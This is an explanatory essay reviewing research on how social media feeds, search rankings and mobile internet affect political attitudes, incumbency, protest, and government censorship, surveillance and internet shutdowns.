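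Related experiments on Facebook had similar results. Showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes. Removing reshared posts cut the amount of political news people saw by more than half. They knew less about the news as a result, but their opinions stayed the same. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that hiding political adverts for six weeks before the election affected neither opinions nor turnout.

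Meta paid for the 2020 research, although the academics had the final say over what they published. A more specific problem is that Meta was changing the ordinary feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes intended to reduce false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. This weakens the finding that the algorithm protects people from untrustworthy sources. The emergency changes are less likely to explain why attitudes didn't change, because the two feeds still differed a great deal.

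In the X experiment, too, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's effect on whom people follow. If a user follows an activist she discovered through For You, she will still see his posts after she goes back to the chronological feed. By 2020, many Facebook users had spent years following accounts that the algorithm had shown them, and a three-month change to their feeds would not have undone that.

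Gauthier and colleagues' data support the first part of this explanation. About 12% of the people who moved to For You followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers then compared what each group would have seen on a chronological feed. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been using For You.

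It is less certain that these new accounts explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. The researchers randomly assigned people's feeds, but not the accounts they followed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to new material. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, but personality could still matter. The Meta experiments tested only switching the algorithm off, so they can't show whether switching it on would have changed Facebook users' opinions.

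Experiments in which people stop using Facebook offer some indirect support, because participants also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, seemed to reduce votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance.

### Choosing which posts to move

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so its effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it contained less uncivil material than the usual feed but more untrustworthy material. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues made a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025.

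Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they scrolled. It used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The study ran for a week in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). When the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, people felt 2.1 points warmer than the comparison group. When it added more of them, people felt 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each shift equals about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes.

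The effects' margins of error extend almost to zero, but the two experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions, which strengthens the evidence. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A much longer experiment also found a small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from 95 credible outlets. Across 9,386 users, the alternatives together reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. News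 knowledge and well-being did not change.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The effect might be larger if a company made the same change for everyone. The company might not lose much, because participants spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. But they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

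### Search results and undecided voters

Experiments on search engines have produced much larger effects. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments, involving 4,556 people in the United States and India, in which participants saw search results that favoured one candidate. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, biased results could shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

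The paper's explanation is that people learn to trust the top result because it is nearly always right about simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky. They then extend the same trust to questions with no single right answer, such as whom to vote for.

Later tests have found similar effects. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports that biased results raised support for the favoured candidate by 44% in one group of 208 people. Their impressions of that candidate barely changed, but their average rating of the opponent fell from 7.1 to 4.4. Noticing the bias may not protect people much. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted further than the rest.

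These figures are a poor guide to what a search company could do to an election. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* explains that the 80% figure describes undecided voters after a single search on an imitation of Google. Outside an experiment, voters also hear from friends, journalists and the candidates, and may have forgotten a search by polling day. The research shows that ranking can strongly influence people who have little other information, but not that Google has ever favoured a candidate.

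### What owners have done on purpose

The clearest report of an owner changing a feed for personal reasons is *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, from the technology newsletter Platformer. In February 2023, President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got about 29 million views while Musk's got 9 million. The article reports that about 80 people then worked, under threat of dismissal, to increase the reach of Musk's posts. They multiplied the posts' scores by 1,000, so that his posts ranked above everyone else's, and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. The company reduced the multiplier within days but didn't remove it.

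Platformer's article relied on internal documents and interviews with insiders. Musk called the article "bogus", according to Fortune (2023). He admitted only to a brief bug in a post quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*.

It is harder to tell whether Musk did anything similar during the 2024 election. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of his posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump in July, while views of other prominent political accounts rose by 57%. But he had become a major figure in the campaign, so more people may have wanted to read him. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge they can't establish the cause without access to X's systems.

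Fortune (2024) set up 12 test accounts that didn't follow Musk, and all of them saw his posts within two sessions. This could happen even if X gave his posts no special treatment, because a feed that promotes popular posts will often show new users one of the platform's most popular accounts. X's published code makes it easier to look for a hidden boost to his posts, but outsiders can't easily confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes.

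### Deciding who has an audience

The experiments on real feeds suggest that platforms can change opinions a little. About 21% of American adults say they use X, according to a Pew survey cited by Science Media Centre Spain. If switching to For You moved all of them by five points on some question, national opinion would shift by about one point. The real figure is probably smaller, because the experiment studied active users and many people use X less. One point could still decide a close referendum. None of these experiments can measure the effect of years of exposure, or what happens when journalists and politicians judge public opinion by the same feed.

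The evidence that platforms can decide who reaches an audience is much stronger. Facebook began reducing political content in its feed in 2021 and reversed the policy in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. Likes and other reactions to the news organisations' posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts by 21 sports leagues, shops and other non-news pages rose by 78%.

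This change was not a randomised experiment, and reactions only indirectly measure how many people saw a post. But the news organisations hadn't cut back on posting, Facebook hadn't lost users, and reactions to news began to recover around the time Meta changed its policy. Together with the drop in news on X from 27% to 11% of posts, this is good evidence that a platform can take away most of a publisher's audience on its service even when readers haven't lost interest.

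A platform has much less control over audiences outside it. Talaga and colleagues found that monthly visitors to some of the same news organisations' websites stayed fairly stable while their Facebook reactions collapsed. Large publishers have websites that readers already know, but a local campaigner whose followers are all on Facebook could lose nearly all of her audience if it stopped showing them her posts, and they might never notice.

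## Whether challengers gained on those in power

Campaigners who depend on Facebook are in a weak position, but the politicians they campaign against may have lost some power too. The best evidence that wider access to information shifted political power comes from the spread of fast mobile internet, which reached different places in different years.

### Phone masts and trust in government

3G, the third generation of mobile networks, was the first to let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. Mobile broadband subscriptions worldwide rose from 0.04 per person in 2007 to 0.70 by 2018. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) matched maps of 3G's expansion to Gallup interviews with 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

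They compared changes in opinion between regions, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose trust in the government falls from 55% to 50% in a region that gets 3G, and from 53% to 51% over the same years in a region that doesn't have it yet. Trust fell by 5 points in the first region and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of 3G is a fall of 3 points. The method works only if, without 3G, trust would have changed by the same amount in both regions.

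Over the decade, 3G reached another 39% of the population in the average region. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought their government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. It lowered a combined measure of approval by about as much as a 2.2-point rise in unemployment would.

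The effect was larger in the countryside and among less educated people, and there was none among people with a university-level education. The knowledge gap hypothesis would suggest the opposite, although a change of opinion doesn't prove that someone has learned anything.

Several checks suggest that the internet caused the change. Trust did not start falling before 3G arrived. The older 2G network, which carried calls and texts, did not reduce approval. Nor did 3G change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge from their own experience.

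Guriev and colleagues also estimated the effect using lightning, which damages phone masts and slowed the spread of 3G in poorer countries. These estimates were about two and a half times as large. In poorer countries, they would imply that 3G persuaded more than 100% of the people it could have persuaded, unless each phone also influenced people who didn't own one. The lightning results are therefore better evidence that 3G lowered approval than of how much.

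### What people found out

If people lost trust because of what they read, the effect should depend on what their government lets them read, and Guriev and colleagues found that it did. In countries that heavily censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but had no effect on approval of the government. The effect was strongest where the internet was free but the government controlled the press and television, so phones gave people news they couldn't get elsewhere. People whose government blocks websites may also be less willing to criticise it to an interviewer, which could hide some of the effect.

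In the eight least corrupt countries, however, which included Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom, 3G raised approval of the government. Guriev and colleagues attribute this to people comparing what they read with what they expected. Someone who reads about scandals abroad may decide that their own government is fairly honest.

They tested this explanation with an index of corruption cases based on analysts' reports about each country. When the index rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought their government was clean fell by 2.9 points in regions with full 3G coverage. In regions without 3G it fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

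A second test used the Panama Papers, 11.5 million leaked documents about offshore companies that became public in April 2016 and implicated many officials in tax fraud and money laundering. The link between 3G and perceived corruption was stronger in countries with more companies in the leak. But it was already stronger there before April 2016, and the increase afterwards was not statistically significant across all countries.

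The increase became significant when Guriev and colleagues left out low-income countries. They argue that corrupt officials there have no access to offshore accounts, and that people see so much corruption directly that they don't need the internet to learn about it. These reasons are sensible, but a result that depends on which countries are included is weaker evidence than the comparison between censored and uncensored countries.

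Exposure can damage a politician's authority without removing him from office. In March 2017, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a 50-minute film on YouTube that accused the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, of corruption. No Russian television channel mentioned it, but Medvedev's approval fell by 10 points within a month. Even among Russians who had never used the internet, nearly 10% had seen the film or heard about it. Medvedev remained prime minister until January 2020.

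### Who gained the votes

Voters in European democracies could remove their governments. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries from 2007 to 2018. Over a decade, 3G mobile internet coverage in the average district rose from 37% to 90% of the population. They estimate that this increase reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 30%.

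Populist parties, which claim to defend ordinary people against a self-serving elite, gained 6.1 points from an average of 26%. Green parties and other non-populist opposition parties gained nothing. Some of the populists' gain came from other parties' voters staying home, since 3G also lowered turnout by 2 points. But populists still gained 2.5 points as a share of all registered voters, so some people must have changed their vote.

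If 3G had only informed voters about their governments' failings, every opposition party should have benefited. Guriev and colleagues suggest that populists' messages may be simpler and better suited to social media. Alternatively, 3G may have arrived just as voters were turning to populism for other reasons. The researchers could not use lightning to check the election results, because it doesn't predict 3G coverage in Europe. In a 2022 article for the IMF, Guriev wrote that mobile broadband explains about half of the recent rise of populism in Europe. That figure is based on the assumption that votes would have changed in the same way everywhere without 3G.

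In Italy, the gains took years to appear. *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) examines the spread of fixed-line broadband there. According to a summary by Guriev and colleagues, the initial fall in turnout helped no party in particular. From 2008, broadband contributed to the rise of the Five Star Movement, a populist party that the comedian Beppe Grillo co-founded in 2009 and that organised largely online. Local protest groups had formed in places with broadband, and many of them joined the new party, so the Italians who gained access became a political force only after they were organised.

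Long-standing ruling parties also lost ground in some poorer countries. Guriev and colleagues cite research suggesting that high-speed internet helped end a ruling coalition's 40-year hold on power in Malaysia. *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low Income Democracies* compared polling stations inside and outside new 3G areas in Malawi. According to PoliSciData's summary, the ruling party's vote share and reports of irregularities both fell in the newly covered areas. The paper deliberately looked at an early period, before the ruling elite had developed a response.

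The internet has sometimes helped incumbents. Gavazza and colleagues found that it made British local elections less competitive and benefited incumbent parties, as Silva (2025) notes in *3G Mobile Internet and Incumbency Advantage*. Their study covered fixed-line broadband before 2011, when people used social media much less.

### Measuring an incumbent's advantage

About 90% of American politicians who seek re-election win, according to research cited in *Social Media and Political Contributions* (2020). This doesn't show how much holding office helps them, because a Democrat in a strongly Democratic district would probably win anyway. Researchers use a method called regression discontinuity to separate the two, by studying seats that almost went to the other party:

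1. Take the districts where the last election was close.
2. Plot the Democrats' share of the vote at the next election against their winning or losing margin at the last one.
3. Fit one line through the districts they won and another through the districts they lost.
4. Measure the jump between the two lines at a margin of zero.

Suppose the Democrats get 60% of the vote in the next election in districts they won by 10 points, and 56% in districts they won by 2. A line through these districts reaches 55% at a margin of zero. If they get 40% in districts they lost by 10 points and 44% in districts they lost by 2, the line through those districts reaches 45%. A few votes decided who holds the seats near zero, so the districts on each side should otherwise be alike. The 10-point gap between the lines at zero is therefore the advantage of holding the seat, at least in competitive districts.

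Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Broadband and the Decline of Incumbency Advantage*, used this method on elections to the US Congress. The incumbency advantage had long averaged 10 percentage points but has fallen to 3 since the late 2000s. It shrank for incumbents in both parties, although at first it shrank more for the party that held the presidency.

They attribute the fall mainly to mobile broadband. The Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026), an account of a lecture by their co-author Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, reports that the advantage fell sooner in areas that got mobile broadband earlier. Voters learned more about both candidates, but this helped only the challengers. People who knew more about a challenger were more likely to support that candidate, while people who knew more about an incumbent were less likely to.

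Silva, another co-author, had already tested the link in a master's thesis by comparing House of Representatives districts with and without 3G. Incumbents had an advantage of about 10 points in districts without 3G, and about 6 points less in districts with it. The advantage was steady in the years before 3G reached a district and fell by nearly 8 points in the year it arrived. In state legislatures, the advantage fell from about 7 points to 4.

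This comparison covers only two House elections, because the coverage maps begin in 2008 and almost every district had 3G by 2012. Silva estimates that House incumbents' average advantage was about 6 points in 2014–16 and 1 point in 2018–20. By then there were no districts without 3G to compare, so something else may have caused the later part of the fall.

Television, by contrast, helped increase the incumbency advantage in House elections during the 1960s, according to Prior's *The Incumbent in the Living Room*. Incumbents received favourable coverage throughout their term and could afford better campaigns. Less-educated voters in districts with a television station knew more about the incumbent and were more likely to vote for them. Stations had to choose whom to cover and usually considered the incumbent more newsworthy, whereas challengers can now publish their own videos.

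### Parties, donors and companies

Political scientists often give another reason for the decline, which is that Americans increasingly vote for a party and pay less attention to the individual candidate, so a member of Congress who has spent years helping constituents gets less credit for it. Myers, Silfa and colleagues emphasise this explanation in *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?* They also estimate that the congressional advantage fell from 11 points up to 2010 to about 4.5 afterwards.

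Mobile internet may have contributed to this partisanship. In *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, Melnikov (2023) studied 1.8 million Gallup interviews from across the United States between 2008 and 2017. After 3G arrived, Democrats became more liberal and more supportive of Democratic candidates, while Republicans moved in the opposite direction.

Which explanation is right matters because a smaller incumbency advantage doesn't always mean that voters have more power over politicians. If voters learn that their representative has done badly and choose someone else, politicians have a reason to do better. But if voters back their party whatever the representative does, a hard-working incumbent can lose her seat because the president is unpopular. Guriev and colleagues' finding that voters knew more about the candidates supports the first explanation, while Melnikov's results support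 the second.

Challengers also gained ground in fundraising. Myers and colleagues applied regression discontinuity to donations in more than 86,000 congressional and state elections. Narrowly winning a seat in Congress raised a party's share of donations at the next election by 24 percentage points up to 2010, and by about 15 points after that.

Small donors accounted for much of the change. Across all the offices in the study, holding a seat used to raise a party's share of donations under $200 by about 18 points, and now raises it by 3. Online fundraising sites such as ActBlue and WinRed may be part of the reason, because they make it easy to support challengers in other states, but Myers and colleagues didn't test this. *Social Media and Political Contributions* found that opening a social media account helped new politicians but not experienced ones.

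Companies continued to favour whoever held office. In the United States they donate through political action committees, which collect money from their staff and shareholders. Holding a congressional seat raised a party's share of corporate committees' money by 49 percentage points up to 2010, and by about 65 points after that. The pattern was similar in all ten industries that Myers and colleagues examined, from defence to healthcare. They conclude that companies are still paying for access to lawmakers.

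A company can donate to whoever wins, so it doesn't need the same person to keep the seat. Voters may have made incumbents less secure without reducing corporate influence over Congress.

### How a network filled the streets in Russia

Unlike candidates in an election, protesters have to organize the event themselves, and many people won't join unless they expect a crowd. In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had helped the protesters. They compared 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend after the election.

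Cities with more VK users might have protested more anyway, perhaps because their residents were younger. To account for this, Enikolopov and colleagues used the way VK first spread. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006, just after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first invited only students there. Their friends and relatives in their home cities joined next. A city that happened to send more students to the university while Durov studied there therefore ended up with more VK users than one that sent them a few years earlier or later.

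In "Social Media and Protest Participation", Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The journal published a corrigendum in 2023, so these figures are best treated as approximate. A city's later VK use was not associated with protests there before VK existed.

VK could have encouraged protest by turning people against the government, or by helping its existing opponents organise. The evidence favours the second explanation. Cities with more VK users gave the government's side more votes in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and the average post on VK was not hostile to the regime. Protests were also less common where users were divided between VK and Facebook. People discussed the fraud on both networks, so the split didn't stop them from learning about it, but it made organising harder.

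Splitting people across networks can prevent a protest. Suppose 150 people in a city would march if they could see that at least 100 others were going. If they all announce their plans on one network, each can see 149 others, and they all go. If half of them use another network, each can see only 74 others, and nobody goes. A network also has no effect if too few people use it. Enikolopov and colleagues found that VK increased protests only above a certain level of use.

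These results support the optimists' expectation that networks would help people challenge their rulers, but not the democratisation hypothesis. Being able to talk to one another helped the protesters more than access to information did. Simple phones may be enough for this kind of communication. Guriev and colleagues cite Manacorda and Tesei's finding that 2G networks helped people protest during economic downturns in Africa, although 2G hadn't lowered approval of governments.

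### What happened after the protests

The Russian protests did not change who held power, and Vladimir Putin won the presidential election in March 2012. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explained why movements like this can grow quickly and then stall. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, money and speakers, and in the process built an organisation that could negotiate and decide what to do next. Social media lets a movement assemble a crowd without that work, so the movement may have no way to make decisions when circumstances change. When the government offered to talk during the 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park, for example, the protesters had no agreed way to choose representatives.

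Tufekci's argument relies on comparing well-known cases, so it can't show how often this happens. Well-organised movements also fail, and some of the movements she describes might never have started without social media.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Recent campaigns were smaller at their peak and relied too heavily on street demonstrations, which do less than strikes to disrupt the economy. Chenoweth also thinks that governments have become better at resisting such campaigns.

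A falling success rate doesn't necessarily mean that challengers have become weaker. Chenoweth counted more new campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. If social media makes campaigns easier to start, the number of campaigns might rise from 10 to 30 and the number that succeed from six to 10. The success rate would then fall from 60% to 33%, even though more governments had fallen. The recorded success rates still contradict the idea that people who can gather a crowd online will usually win.

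Some successful challengers then make it harder for anyone to challenge them. A party can win a fair election and use its majority to take over the courts, the public broadcaster or the body that runs elections. In *Mobile Broadband Accountability, Populism, and Misinformation*, Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025) credit mobile broadband with making politicians more accountable, but write that it has also weakened democratic institutions by boosting populism and misinformation. In her lecture, Zhuravskaya welcomed the increase in political turnover but expressed the same reservation about winners who weaken institutions.

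Jair Bolsonaro won Brazil's presidency in 2018 after a campaign that spread false stories on a large scale through WhatsApp, a case Guriev and colleagues describe in their 3G paper. He lost the 2022 election, and in 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup to stay in power. In Europe, too, 3G reduced the vote for populist parties once they were in government. Mobile internet may therefore help voters remove the populists it helped to elect, provided elections remain fair.

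### Autocracies and established democracies

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 studies in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*. Some of the studies linked digital media to greater political participation and to people getting more political information, often in autocracies and new democracies. Others linked it to lower political trust, more support for populists and greater polarisation, especially in established democracies.

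Most of the 496 studies report correlations, so they can't show that digital media caused these differences. Researchers have also studied the United States and western Europe far more than most autocracies. But the pattern fits Guriev and colleagues' finding that uncensored 3G had the largest effect where the government controlled the press.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues count lower political trust as likely to harm democracy. But Guriev and colleagues found that trust fell most where people had more to discover about their government, and rose in the least corrupt countries. A citizen who stops trusting a corrupt minister has become better informed. It is more worrying if she also stops trusting the courts and election officials who could remove him. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G lowered confidence in the courts and in the honesty of elections.

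## How governments used the same networks

Mobile internet did not lower approval of governments that heavily censored it. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), Evgeny Morozov had warned that authoritarian governments would use the internet for censorship, propaganda and surveillance. He pointed out that secret police, who once tortured activists to find out whom they knew, could now look up the activists' friends on Facebook. He also doubted that cheap access would turn people into dissidents, because he thought most would rather be entertained.

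Morozov relied mainly on examples, but the pattern he described became common. In *How Dictators’ Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders’ Choices*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, later wrote about a wave of repression that relies on targeted surveillance, blocking and disinformation.

### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides Chinese censorship into three methods, which Roberts (2017) set out in testimony to an American congressional commission:

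- Fear is the threat of punishment, which makes people censor themselves.
- Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. The main example is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country.
- Flooding buries unwelcome information under distracting or favourable material.

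The government uses fear mostly against journalists, activists and people with large online followings. Ordinary users rarely face punishment for what they write. Roberts argues that censorship works like a tax on information for them, because they need more time or money to get it.

A small obstacle can have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would read a report about a chemical leak if it were one click away, but only 50 of them would spend half an hour getting past a block. The block cuts the report's readership by 95%, although everyone can still reach the report. It also isolates the remaining readers. Without the block, a reader with ten friends among the 1,000 could have discussed the leak with all of them. With it, there is about a 60% chance that none of those friends has read the report.

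In a survey described in Roberts's book *Censored*, 60% of urban Chinese respondents had used the internet, and 52% of those, or just under a third of the sample, knew about the Firewall and the ways around it. About one in six of those who knew, or 5% of all respondents, had ever got past it. The others mostly said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid. People may hide their fear from an interviewer, but the Beijing students ignored free access to foreign news, which also suggests that fear is not the main reason.

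People who get past the Firewall tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics. Roberts therefore compares the censorship to a regressive tax, which falls most heavily on those with the least. The censorship also provokes little anger, because people rarely notice a missing post and may blame a blocked page on a technical fault. In her experiments, people who ran into censorship became less supportive of it.

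### What Chinese officials delete and what they write

In a 2013 study, Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan also examined millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. They downloaded the posts before the censors could reach them, then checked which had disappeared. In a second study, they submitted their own posts, with randomly varied content, to see which ones the censors removed.

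*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) summarises studies which found that Chinese censors allowed much criticism of the government and its officials but removed discussions that could lead to collective action, such as a protest. This fits the evidence from Russia that networks threaten a government more by helping people organise than by informing them. Criticism can even help the central government monitor local officials. But these studies are more than a decade old, and Roberts noted in 2017 that President Xi Jinping had tightened censorship, so officials may now tolerate less criticism.

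The 2017 paper examined posts that officials wrote while posing as ordinary people. Many journalists and academics believed the government paid people 50 Chinese cents a post, about eight American cents, to argue with its critics. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from the emails. Government agencies had written more than 99% of them, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents a post.

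About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and almost none argued with anybody. The posts came in bursts, often around events that might lead to protests. After riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the district circulated an email about them at 5.30pm. By 8pm it had reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

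King and colleagues found similar posts by suspected government accounts in a random sample of 100 other counties. To check that they had identified the accounts correctly, they asked the owners whether they had experience of guiding public opinion online. Among those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known government posters and 19% of other users.

Their estimate that officials fabricate 448 million posts a year is less reliable. They calculated that officials in Zhanggong fabricated about 154,000 posts in a year, or 0.53 for each internet user, then scaled this up to the province and from there to the country. But they used a lower count of the province's internet users when scaling up to the country than when scaling up to the province, which raised the estimate. Multiplying Zhanggong's rate by China's 618 million internet users would give about 328 million. Both figures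 depend on the rest of the country having the same rate as this one district.

King and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the posts distracted anyone. They estimated that about 212 million of the some 80 billion posts on commercial sites each year were of this kind, or roughly one in 380, although a burst at the right moment could be much more noticeable.

### Surveillance and the choice of whom to punish

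In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) develops a theory in which surveillance can make even people who never oppose the government worse off. A dictator who can't tell who his opponents are has to buy off everyone, for example with public services. If surveillance identifies the most determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, and 100 of them would organise an uprising if they were discontented. Keeping everyone content costs £20 each, or £200,000. A surveillance system that identifies the 100 costs £50,000, and imprisoning them costs £500 each, another £50,000. The government saves £100,000, and the other 9,900 people each lose £20 of benefits. Like the letting company, the government can offer worse terms because it knows more about people.

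Xu tested the theory with a difference-in-differences comparison, the method used in the 3G research. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, reports that Xu found more digital surveillance led to more targeted repression. Xu (2022) later combined experiments, a national survey, and a natural experiment based on a 2015 explosion in the city of Tianjin, and found that digital surveillance also discourages people from taking part in politics. Xu argues that digital surveillance can expand without much resistance because it is unobtrusive.

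A government that wants to watch its opponents online has to leave them connected. In *Repression Technology*, a study of the Syrian civil war, Gohdes (2020) argues that internet access gave the government intelligence for targeting individuals, especially in areas it didn't fully control. Cutting access made it harder for the opposition to organise, but also left the government with less information about whom to target, so its violence became more indiscriminate.

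Gohdes's evidence covers internet access in Syria's 14 governorates and more than 65,000 killings by government forces between 2013 and 2015. Shutdowns were more frequent in opposition-held areas, and coincided more often there with indiscriminate offensives, according to *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020). This fits her argument, but it doesn't show that losing the internet caused the army to kill less selectively, because commanders who had already decided to bomb a town might have cut its connection first.

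Governments may also use shutdowns to hide killings. Researchers can estimate how many deaths went unrecorded by comparing separate lists of victims. If two groups each list 100 deaths and 50 names appear on both, each group has probably recorded about half the deaths, so the total is around 200. In an earlier study of Syria, Gohdes found no systematic rise in unrecorded killings on days without internet. She concluded that the government either wasn't using blackouts to conceal massacres or was failing to conceal them.

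The internet shutdown during Iran's protests in November 2019 made killings harder to document. Amnesty International took six months to identify details of more than 304 people killed by government forces, and some witnesses had deleted their videos for fear of arrest.

Governments also influence who gets internet access. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Nils Weidmann and colleagues compared internet use among ethnic groups around the world. Groups excluded from national power had significantly lower rates of internet use than groups that shared in it, and economic and technological differences did not explain the gap. Governments may have kept these groups offline deliberately, or officials may have neglected their regions. Either way, people who might have had the most reason to challenge the government had less access.

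### When a block backfires

Friction works less well when people notice it. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Roberts and William Hobbs tracked the effect using app rankings and social media posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting to Instagram each day fell by almost half, but the rest kept posting, which required a VPN. In one day, the app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

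These VPNs also gave people access to everything else the Firewall blocked. New Twitter accounts in the sample rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. The newcomers at first followed mostly entertainment and sports accounts, but they soon mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who only wanted their photographs back also gained access to banned political news.

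The timing suggests that blocking Instagram caused the jump in Twitter use in mainland China. Use jumped when Instagram disappeared, not when the protests began three days earlier, and Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, had no similar jump. But the totals are rough because only a small minority of users tag their location.

The block still drove away nearly half of Instagram's users. A government can avoid much of the gateway effect by blocking services before people grow used to them, or by making sure good domestic alternatives exist. It has less control over a sudden crisis. VPN use also rose in the days after the Tianjin explosion, and Roberts has called such moments the "Achilles heel of friction", according to Stanford APARC.

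### Cutting the connection

During a crisis, some governments cut off the internet altogether. The digital-rights group Access Now and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 213 in 2019, according to *When repression meets resistance* (2026). The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts, and part of the increase may come from better monitoring. Myanmar had the most, with 95, followed by India, a democracy, with 65. The total leaves out most of the disruption in Russia, where Access Now catalogued only 17 domestic shutdowns but thought there might have been hundreds or thousands.

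Full shutdowns also hurt businesses and officials, so Iran and Russia have been building networks they can close to most people while keeping parts of them running. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Iranian government cut most people off for about 88 days. Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that this was the longest nationwide shutdown the research group Freedom House has recorded. By May, Iranians who consented to surveillance could buy "Internet Pro", which gave them access to the global internet at five times the normal price. Selective access like this reduces the trade-off that Gohdes described, because the government can silence most people and still watch those who remain connected.

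Russia has drawn up a list of approved services, including state media and a state-owned messaging app, that providers should keep running during shutdowns. But during restrictions in May 2026, people reported that they couldn't open even the approved sites.

As people keep finding ways around the restrictions, governments try to block those too. Satellite internet can bypass national networks, and Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at it in 2025, up from four in 2024. Iran jammed signals from the satellite provider Starlink, and a man whom officers accused of owning a Starlink terminal died after a violent arrest.

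Freedom House's annual assessment found that internet freedom declined worldwide for the 16th year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it covered and improved in eight. Freedom House (2025) reported that conditions had worsened in 27 countries and improved in 17 a year earlier, but it covered 72 countries, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

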